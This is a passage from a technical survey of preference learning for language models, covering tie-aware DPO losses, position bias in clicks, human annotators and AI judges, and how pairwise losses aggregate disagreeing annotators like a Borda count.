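| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

The first row shows that a model trained without ties doesn't treat tied translations as equal. Its reward differences average close to zero only because large positive and negative values cancel out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, most of these differences imply a probability near 0% or 100% that one translation is preferred to the other. Dropping close pairs from training therefore leaves the model with strong preferences that nobody expressed, between translations that the metric could hardly separate.

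No person marked any of these pairs as a tie, because Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset in which annotators had marked ties. They name this as a limitation. They also used BLEURT both to label the translation pairs and to score the final translations, so a difference that BLEURT can't detect would count as a tie at both stages. They set $\nu$ to 3 and $\nu_D$ to 1 on the assumption that equal responses tie half the time, and didn't tune either value.

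### TODO and later methods

Guo and colleagues developed a nearly identical loss, TODO, with a lower threshold of 0.5. At that setting, two equally good responses have only about a 24% chance of a tie. They trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored by GPT-4, the Mistral model did best without ties. As the share of ties rose from 0% to 30%, its score fell from 6.74 to 6.24 with TODO and from 6.46 to 6.14 with DPO. The Llama model trained with TODO did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91, compared with 6.74 without ties.

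TODO's lead of 0.28 for Mistral with 0% ties can't come from learning about ties, because without tied pairs TODO is DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5. Some of its advantage elsewhere probably comes from the margin too. Every set had 20,000 pairs, so adding ties meant removing clear preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether a tie is as useful as a clear preference, which is a stricter test than whether a developer who already has both should keep the ties.

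The researchers also used Arena votes, where people had marked the ties themselves. When ties made up 17% of the data, TODO's accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. These results are consistent with human ties containing information that only a tie-aware loss can use. However, the differences are small, and both methods improved on MT Bench when the Arena ties were added.

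A more recent method, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), looks for ties in data that has no tie labels. It treats each recorded preference as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, and estimates which by comparing the model's current reward difference for the pair with a running average. A difference well above the average suggests that the label is right, one well below suggests that it is reversed, and one close to the average suggests a tie. Training then mixes three losses according to these estimates. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%.

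This is risky because the evidence for a tie comes from the model being trained. If the model hasn't yet learned to recognise a wrong painkiller dose, its reward difference for that pair may be unremarkable, and the method can then weaken or reverse the label the model needed to learn from. Cho and colleagues reduce the risk by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting labels only when confidence in the estimate is high.

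*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on ties, using prompts with several correct answers. To pass, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the plain and polished painkiller answers are both correct and a third answer is dangerous. Rewards of 5, 4.5 and 1 pass. Rewards of 5, 2 and 1 have the right order but fail, because the difference in style affects the reward more than the difference in safety. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out all of the benchmark's 102 tie cases because they don't fit its setting.

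### Four meanings of a tie

An annotator who marks a tie could mean several things, and they call for different training.

| What the annotator means | Example | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | The same correct dose, as a sentence or as a list | Leave their relative frequency alone |
| I can't see a difference | Two doses, one of them wrong, judged by someone who can't check | Treat the judgment as missing and ask someone better informed |
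| They can't be compared | A blunt, complete answer to a frightened patient, and a kind but vague one | Keep both available and let the user's needs decide |
| Both are bad | Two dangerous doses | Make both rarer |

When annotators have a single tie button, all four cases produce the same label. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses therefore treat them identically and pull the two rewards together, which is right when the responses are equally good.

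Training on ties can be harmful when annotators report a tie because they missed an error. Suppose 30% of annotators notice a wrong dose and choose the correct answer, while 70% report a tie. With $\nu$ at 3, the Rao-Kupper loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.69. If 99% of annotators choose a correctly spelled answer over one with a typo, and 1% report a tie, the loss is lowest at 5.7. Dropping the ties would work better for the dose, because everyone who noticed the error chose the right answer. So the best treatment of a tie depends on its cause, which the label doesn't record.

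Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that ties aren't noise, because human values leave some options roughly equivalent and others incomparable. A single reward can't represent incomparable responses, since any two numbers are either equal or in order. Xu et al. also distinguish ties from disagreement. Ten annotators who all mark a tie share an attitude, while ten who split evenly between the responses don't, although both groups lead to equal rewards.

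One way to tell incomparability from indifference is to improve one response slightly. Someone who finds the blunt and kind answers exactly equal should prefer the blunt one once an editor fixes its typos. Someone who can't compare them probably still can't choose, even though the edited version is plainly better than the original.

The Rao-Kupper model can't reproduce that pattern with one threshold for every pair. If 90% of annotators choose the edited blunt answer over the original, then with $\nu$ at 3 their rewards must be 3.3 apart. The kind answer's best position for tying with both is halfway between them, 1.65 from each, where the model predicts ties only 31% of the time. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary between pairs, which could fit these judgments, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues built this into DPO.

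Ties between two bad responses are common. Of the Arena votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were for "both are bad" and 18.7% were for an ordinary tie. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) models the two kinds of tie separately by adding an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero. A "both bad" vote is more likely when both real chatbots have low scores, so such votes lower their scores. This gives the scores a meaningful zero point, which ordinary comparisons can't provide. A reward model could use the same idea.

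DPO can't adopt it so easily because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a tie model works in DPO only if it depends on the reward difference alone. Otherwise, the term that sums over every possible response doesn't cancel. Suppose the reference model answers the painkiller question with one dangerous dose 45% of the time, another dangerous dose 45% of the time, and advice to ask a pharmacist 10% of the time. An annotator compares the two dangerous answers and marks a tie because both could kill someone. The tie-aware loss is already at its minimum for that pair, so the judgment doesn't change the model, which still gives a dangerous dose 90% of the time.

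## Position bias in clicks, human annotation and AI judges

An annotator who can't tell two responses apart and has no tie option must still choose one, and the responses' positions on the screen may determine the choice. The pairwise logistic loss can't account for this because it uses only which response won. Search researchers encountered the problem much earlier because much of their training data came from clicks, and users mostly click results near the top.

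### Clicks and examination

A relevant result in tenth place may get few clicks because few users look that far down. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assumed that a user clicks a result if and only if they examine it and find it relevant. In their model, the chance of examination, $p_r$, depends only on the result's rank $r$.

An older approach was to infer that users preferred the result they clicked to the ones they had skipped above it. Those inferences are fairly accurate, but they all contradict the displayed order, so a model trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

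Joachims and colleagues instead divide each click by its chance of examination. If users examine the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone examines. On average, each relevant result then counts once per search, wherever the engine placed it. They put these weights on RankSVM's hinge loss. With $s$ for a document's score and $y_j$ for the document that received click $j$, the training minimises

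$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{p_{r_j}}\sum_{y\neq y_j}\max\big(0,\;1-s(y_j)+s(y)\big)$$

plus a term that keeps the model simple. The method doesn't need to know whether the user saw the other documents. It also tolerates accidental clicks, provided that users click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones.

The researchers estimated the examination probabilities with a small experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. If the same document gets a quarter as many clicks at rank 8 as at the top, users examine rank 8 a quarter as often. The researchers then trained one model with the weights and one without, mixed the two rankings on the same page, and counted which model's results users clicked. The weighted model won 95 searches and lost 60, with 102 ties.

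In simulations, extra clicks hardly improved the unweighted model because they all had the same bias. With few clicks, though, it did better than the weighted model, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks made the weighted model erratic. Capping the weights reduced that problem.

### Why preference tuning rarely corrects for position

The weights correct for results that users did not look at. An annotator is paid to read both responses, and if they do, both examination probabilities are 1 and the correction changes nothing. Position may still bias the judgment itself, so that the same text seems better in one place than in another. Joachims and colleagues mention this kind of bias in search, where users trust high-ranked results, but they leave it out of their main model.

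Developers also control the order of the responses. Shuffling two responses on an annotation form has no downside, whereas a search engine that shuffles its results gives some users a worse page. Because randomizing looks like a complete solution, there seems to be little reason to change the loss. None of the pairwise losses that Wang and colleagues compared on HelpSteer2 has a term for the position in which an annotator saw each response. (LambdaLoss uses positions in the model's own ranking of the responses.) If a dataset records only the chosen and the rejected response, nobody can correct for position later.

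### Bradley-Terry with a position term

Statisticians had extended the Bradley-Terry model to order effects by 1977. Let $d$ be the reward of response A minus that of response B, and let $b$ be a bonus for first place. Then

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\begin{cases}\sigma(d+b)&\text{if A comes first}\\ \sigma(d-b)&\text{if B comes first}\end{cases}$$

A negative $b$ favors the item shown second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for AI judges and estimates a separate $b$ for each judge.

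Suppose $d$ and $b$ are both 1. A wins 88% of the time when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second. If the order is random, A wins 69% of the time on average, and fitting a loss that ignores position gives a difference of $\log(0.69/0.31)$, or 0.80, instead of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tuned model then favours A by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 22,000. More data won't correct this underestimate. The ranking is still correct, because with random placement the better response always wins more than half of the comparisons, however large the position bonus.

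The same formula describes an annotator with no particular preference for the first response. Rao and Kupper's annotator can't perceive differences below a threshold. If that annotator picks the first response in every such case, their choices follow the model above exactly, with the threshold as $b$.

Without randomization, the bonus becomes part of the learned reward. If A always comes first, the learned difference is 2, and if it always comes second, the difference is 0. A reward model scores each response separately, without its position, so it can only fit the bonus to some trait of the text. A developer might compare an old model with a new one and always put the new model's responses first. If the two are equally good and $b$ is 1, the reward model learns to add 1 for whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, perhaps its length or its headings. Putting the new model first only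 60% of the time would still produce a learned difference of 0.19, which at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the ratio of new-style to old-style responses by about six.

A developer who notices position bias afterwards may be unable to correct for it. If the new model's response always comes first, a bonus of 1 for first place explains the choices exactly as well as an extra reward of 1 for every new response. Cai and colleagues prove when these two explanations can be told apart. It is enough to judge the same pair in both orders, or to compare three responses in all three pairings, even if each pair appears in only one order. The explanations can't be told apart if every comparison is between an old response and a new one, always in the same order.

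### A model of inattentive annotators

A fixed bonus assumes that quality can outweigh position if the difference is large enough. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, started from the crowdsourcing platforms where some workers don't look at the content at all. Their model, factorBT, supposes that worker $k$ judges on the merits with probability $q_k$ and otherwise reacts to something irrelevant:

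$$P(A\text{ over }B)=q_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(\rho_k x)$$

For position, $x$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $\rho_k$ measures how strongly worker $k$ favors the left. Other irrelevant features, such as the page's background design, can be modeled in the same way. Training estimates $q_k$ and $\rho_k$ for each worker along with the item scores.

Workers who sometimes choose by position alone distort strong preferences the most. Take a worker who judges on the merits 80% of the time and otherwise picks the left response, with the sides randomized. Under the plain logistic loss, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.78, about the same as with the fixed bonus. But a true difference of 4.6, where 99% of careful annotators agree, becomes 2.1, compared with 4.2 under a fixed bonus of 1. So a few inattentive workers distort near-unanimous preferences, which may include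 the ones about safety, more than a slight position bias shared by all workers does.

Bugakova and colleagues at Yandex tested factorBT on 13,856 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. They added simulated workers who always chose passage A, until half the workers were simulated. FactorBT's accuracy held steady while the other methods' fell. It was also the most accurate method before they added any simulated workers, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias too.

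In another test, workers on a crowdsourcing platform owned by Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. Some workers could recognise the Yandex design and tended to favour it. When the researchers added simulated workers who always picked the left page, only factorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model still ranked Google higher throughout. On a second dataset, they added some workers who always picked the left page and others who always picked Yandex. FactorBT still found the better page, but a simpler model with one reliability score per worker and no bias terms gave steadier results. FactorBT also needs someone to name the irrelevant features in advance.

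### Order effects in people

In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to no preference. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from pairs where one response was only "slightly better" (18.5% for the second, 14.8% for the first). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression.

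It is hard to tell from their data whether the gap reflects position or a real difference in quality. The helpfulness ratings favoured the second response by a similar amount, 39.3% to 33.9%, which would fit a difference in quality. But annotators gave those ratings in the same session, just before comparing the two responses, so the ratings may contain the same order effect. If the gap came entirely from position, it would correspond to a bonus of roughly 0.13 for appearing second when the responses are evenly matched. Placing responses in random order would make a bonus of that size practically harmless.

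A change on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gives clearer evidence that position affects votes. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, then switched to random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) compared votes before and after the change. Of two answers with equal scores, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page.

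With 15 answers on the page, the older one won about 45% of these votes when it came first and 35% when the order was random. Burghardt and colleagues infer that it won about 25% when it came second. In the position model, those figures correspond to a bonus of 0.45 and a true difference of 0.65 in favour of the newer answer. Putting the older answer first therefore offset about two thirds of its disadvantage.

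The direction of the bias varies, however. In a controlled experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the same researchers showed workers either two or eight answers in random order. Workers favoured answers near the top when they saw eight, but the last answer when they saw two. When the researchers added invented popularity scores and sorted the answers by them, workers favoured the top answer in both cases. HelpSteer2's annotators, who also compared two answers, leaned towards the second as well.

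Showing each pair in both orders lets us measure the bonus directly. Some judges will pick whichever option is shown first both times, and some will pick whichever is shown second. In the position model, the first pattern is $e^{2b}$ times as frequent as the second, whatever the reward difference. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran this test on people and 16 language models in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. GPT-4 picked the first option both times in 17% of pairs and the second both times in 6%, which gives a bonus of 0.52. ChatGPT did so in 38% and 3% of pairs, which gives a bonus of about 1.3.

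When shown each pair in both orders, human annotators chose their more favoured position both times in 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for Vicuna, an open model of the time. Choosing by coin toss would give about 25%. The annotators were therefore often inconsistent, but without the rate for the other position, we can't tell whether this was position bias or ordinary error.

### Order effects in AI judges

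An AI model supplied the labels in most of the listwise experiments and in part of Olmo 3's preference data, so the biases of AI judges can now enter training directly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026, using about 541,000 judgments. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of one position was from 50%. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, this gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. More capable models tended to do better, but the gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

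Counting how often a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped helps to detect position bias. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and have objectively correct answers. Repeating the same question doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias in the test but almost perfect repeatability (0.992 out of 1), because it kept choosing the same position. A small average bias can also be misleading, since a judge may favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

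Swapping the order of the responses changes verdicts more often in other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, and on average they gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time when the order was swapped. Even the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. The average was 28.9% when labels disclosed the advertising and 33.9% when they didn't.

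The same judge can also behave quite differently across tasks. Four studies from 2026 tested GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of good answers and repeated each comparison 50 times. *BayesJudge* (2026) used summaries, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used long texts.

| Study | Material | GPT-4o-mini's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
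| Norman and colleagues | Chat responses | 12.7% change after a swap |
| Yagubyan | 29 pairs of good answers | First place wins the majority on 21 |
| *BayesJudge* | Summaries | Second place wins both times on 273 pairs, first place on 27 |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Long texts | Same place wins both times on up to 78.7% of pairs |

Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias varies as much between tests. Its choices departed from 50% by 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but on the summaries in *BayesJudge* it picked whichever one came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first only once. The estimated position terms there were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all in favour of second place. If a term of −2.35 works like the bonus above, it reduces a true difference of 1 to 0.35 even when the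 order is perfectly random.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the responses are similar in quality. In Yagubyan's pairs, for example, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored the answers separately, yet the judges still picked winners in direct comparisons. On average, 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for their pair.

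### Swapping, filtering and modelling

A developer with verdicts in both orders can average them, keep only those that agree, or estimate the bonus and remove it. These methods lead to different rewards. The table continues the example in which the true difference and the bonus are both 1, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Treatment | Learned difference | Tuned model favours the better response by |
|---|---|---|
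| Average the two orders | 0.80 | 3,000 times |
| Keep only consistent verdicts | 2.00 | 485 million times |
| Fit the position term | 1.00 | 22,000 times |

Averaging over both orders has the same effect as randomizing the order, with less noise but twice as many judgments. Cai and colleagues point out that the averaged choices generally don't fit any Bradley-Terry model, because the differences don't all shrink by the same proportion. With a position bonus of 1, true differences of 1 and 2 become 0.80 and 1.67, so two differences of 1 now add up to 1.60 instead of 1.67.

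Filtering keeps a win for A only if A wins in both positions, which has probability $\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(d-b)$. The ratio of this to the corresponding probability for B is $e^{2d}$, so the bonus cancels but the learned difference is twice the true one. This assumes that the judge's errors in the two orders are independent. If the judge makes the same error both times, the learned difference is 1.43, which is still too large.

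Filtering out pairs whose verdict changes with the order of the responses removes many near-ties, so the remaining data exaggerate how much responses differ, as they do when a developer drops ties. With a position bonus of 1 and independent errors, filtering keeps 39% of pairs between equally good responses, 50% of pairs with a true difference of 1 and 95% of pairs with a true difference of 4. A developer could instead keep the inconsistent pairs and label them as ties, but a judge with a strong position bias may also change its verdict on pairs that are far from equal.

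*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) found that whether it is worth filtering out choices that change with image order depends on the judge. Seo tested judges that pick the best of three or four images, showing them the images for each of 300 prompts in three orders and comparing their choices with human ratings they never saw. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. It made the same choice in all three orders on only 40% of prompts. Those choices clearly beat random selection, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its choices on the other prompts were slightly worse than random. For a larger judge with almost no position bias, the same filter mostly discarded good decisions.

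A majority vote over the three orders kept every prompt and raised the smaller judge's advantage over random selection from 0.039 to 0.065. Relying instead on agreement with a second judge worked poorly. The second judge was weaker and also favoured early positions, and the choices the two agreed on were worse than random.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends modelling position bias instead of removing the items it affects. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment in which older language models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Dropping those items moved the win rate for AI-written text by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most, so how position bias is handled could matter more than many differences between the models.

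Modelling position bias works only if the bonus is right. GPT-4o-mini favoured first place on one task and second place on another, so a correction estimated on chat responses could make labels for summaries worse. In Żatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 picked the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Developers have to estimate the bonus on the kind of data they want to correct, with a suitable model of the bias. A fixed bonus and an inattentive worker can have similar effects on labels when preferences are weak, but need very different corrections when preferences are strong.

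Some developers try to train position bias out of the judge. The survey on reward modelling describes methods that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, as well as for being correct. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method to train a model that reads both responses and explains which is better. They duplicated the training pairs with the responses and labels swapped, so the model couldn't learn to favour a position. This doesn't remove any position bias in the annotators' original choices, because a response they chose for its place on the screen is still labelled as better in the swapped copy.

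Grading one response at a time doesn't entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that AI judges also favour certain positions in the list of possible scores. Rotating the list evened out which positions they chose, but it clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the most biased judges.

### Effects on the learned rewards

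A tuned model produces a single answer, so position bias in its training data doesn't teach it to prefer a place on the screen. If the order was random and position gave the same bonus in every pair, the bias only makes the preferences in the data look weaker. In practice the bonus varies, and annotators may rely on position more when they can't check what they are reading.

Suppose that in the painkiller data, a correct dose is truly worth 2 more than a wrong one, and polished prose is worth 1.5 more than plain prose. Annotators see polish easily, so position has no effect on those comparisons, and the reward model learns the full 1.5. Doses are hard to check, so annotators rely heavily on position, which gives the answer in the favored slot a bonus of 2. Even with the order randomized, the learned value of a correct dose falls to 1.05. The plain, correct answer should have a reward 0.5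 higher than the polished, dangerous one, but the reward model puts it 0.45 lower. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would then give the dangerous one about 90 times as often as the correct one. This would happen even though the better answer won more often than not in every kind of pair the annotators compared.

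## Disagreeing annotators and the vote inside the loss

Annotators who read every response carefully can still disagree because they want different things from an answer. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about the survival rate for their illness. Response A states the figure bluntly, B states it with a gentle explanation, and C offers comfort and leaves the figure out. 55% of the annotators value directness and rank the responses A, B, C, while the other 45% value kindness and rank them B, C, A. Neither group has made a mistake, so collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

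The reward model must still give each response one reward, and nothing in its input identifies the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include annotators' values and, in a dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which of the two the annotators were told to judge.

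### The Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 18th-century France. An option gets one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. With 100 annotators, the patient example gives these scores:

| Response | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda count | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
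| B (gentle) | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| C (no figure) | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pairwise logistic loss ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so it can rank B above A even when a majority prefers A to B. Their theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any reward. A small penalty on large rewards guarantees that the loss has a minimum.

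The proof needs little more than the slope of the loss, which for each pair is the predicted choice share minus the actual one. At the minimum, the slopes for all of a response's comparisons cancel, so its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_z P(y\text{ over }z)$$

Both sums run over all the responses and count $y$ as beating itself half the time. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher count must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments, published well before Bradley and Terry's work.

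In the patient example, the loss is lowest when B's reward is 0.53 above A's and A's is 0.99 above C's. The reward model then predicts that 63% of annotators would choose B over A, but only 45% do. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to give A and B equally often would give B about 200 times as often as A. If annotators had compared only A and B, the same loss would have made A about seven times as common as B.

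Training on whole rankings doesn't restore the majority's choice. The Plackett-Luce model fits these rankings best when $e^r$, rescaled to sum to 1, is 0.27 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.16 for C. B's lead over A in reward grows to 0.75, and the tuned model gives B about 1,900 times as often as A.

### When the theorem's conditions fail

Developers rarely compare every pair equally often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to DPO and to datasets where some responses appear more often than others. A response's score is then its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the data. In the patient example, if A and B are equally common, A overtakes B once C makes up less than 10% of the responses. B's lead comes from the fact that every annotator prefers it to C, which nobody ranks first. The order of A and B therefore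 depends on how common C is, which is another failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

To see how often the mix of responses could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the Borda order on 306 questions and the winner on 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough. These figures include every question where the result could change, so an ordinary dataset would produce the wrong winner on fewer of them.

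A real reward model also can't set the reward for each response independently, because similar texts get similar rewards. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences. But when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the logistic and hinge losses can both rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. An extreme case is a reward model that registers only polish. If polished responses win most comparisons, it will give a higher reward to a polished answer that recommends a lethal dose than to a plain, correct one, even if every annotator who saw the pair chose the plain answer.

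### A fault or a compromise

Response A would beat either rival in a two-way vote. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many of them think a voting rule should always select it. The case for selecting A is especially strong because more than half of annotators rank it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which three people in a group of five like blue best, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. The paper describes this outcome as counterintuitive and discusses what properties a tuning method should have instead.

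But there is also a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which may suit a chatbot that has to answer everyone. Critics reply that it favours bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups, in which one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. The effect on the tuned model is small here, because a medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model would write medium summaries 1.14 times as often as short ones. Tuning on the true average rewards would instead make short summaries 28 times as common as medium ones.

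On the welfare view, the best response is the one with the highest average value to people, and rankings alone can't identify it. The table gives two sets of values that both produce the rankings in the patient example.

| What matters most to the directness group | Its values for A, B, C | The kindness group's values for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunt style | 10, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 5.50 | 2.45 |
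| Getting the figure | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 5.50 | 9.45 |

A majority vote picks A in both cases and the Borda count picks B, so each rule is right in one case. In the first case, the logistic loss ranks B first even though the majority agrees with the average values on every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. In their main example, which breaks this condition, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, including it is worth 1.2 units on average, but training on the users' choices teaches the chatbot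 to leave it out.

### Averages that choices can't reveal

Even if the Bradley-Terry model fits each annotator, pooling their choices hides much of the information about how strongly each one feels. Suppose a fifth of annotators have a reward difference of 10 in favour of response A, while the rest have a difference of 0.51 in favour of B. Each response wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent, yet A's average reward is 1.59 higher. If every annotator's preference were reversed, each response would still win half the time, but B's average reward would be 1.59 higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the order of average rewards from anonymous choices.

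Shirali and colleagues also found a loss that can recover the true average reward difference from richer data. An annotator of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Among those pairs, the odds of one option being chosen over the other are the product of the individual annotators' odds, so the log odds are the sum of their reward differences. With one annotator from the fifth and four from the rest, that sum is $10-4\times0.51$, or about 7.96, and dividing by five gives the true average of 1.59. But these five annotators would all agree only about 2% of the time. They prove that with more than three types, any loss of this general kind that finds the best model must discard the disagreements.

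The researchers tested the loss on chatbot responses with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The share of test pairs ordered in line with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. They redrew the three judgments on each pair until all three agreed, so these gains don't account for the discarded labels.

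### Distortion

A developer who can't find the best response may still find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far short of the best a method can fall. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\eta$ sets how reliably users pick what they value more. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value that the method's model achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, users get on average a fifth of the value that the best permitted model would give them.

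The researchers compare reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model, with DPO and Nash learning. Nash learning has no rewards and looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Without a limit on KL divergence, this is the maximal lottery from *Jackpot!*, which always gives A in the patient example. The table shows the bounds for large $\eta$.

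| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or have no bound at all |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

An example with $\eta = 10$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Each response wins half of its comparisons, because the minority's near-certain choice of the special response balances the majority's slight preference for the others. No method can identify the special response from these comparisons, although its average value is five times that of any other. If there are many responses to choose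 from, a method will usually pick one of the others.

The KL limit makes RLHF much worse because it can rule out the responses that the reward model learned most about. In an example with $\eta$ still at 10, nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 4,000 values only B, at 1. Almost all the comparisons are with C. That minority makes B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. This mistake would do no harm if the reference model could easily produce C. But if the reference model almost never produces C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B, and RLHF picks B, whose average value is 1/400 of A's.

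Something similar could happen when a developer fills a dataset with responses from a much stronger model. However, Gölz and colleagues' proof depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference model tends to write. They leave open whether RLHF can do as badly when the two match. RLHF's distortion has no bound when the method of choosing pairs makes some responses more likely to appear together.

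The bounds describe the worst-case population, so they don't show which method does better on any given one. When the directness group mainly wants the figure, Nash learning chooses A, which has an average value of 5.5, while RLHF would choose B, which has 9.45.

### One label per comparison

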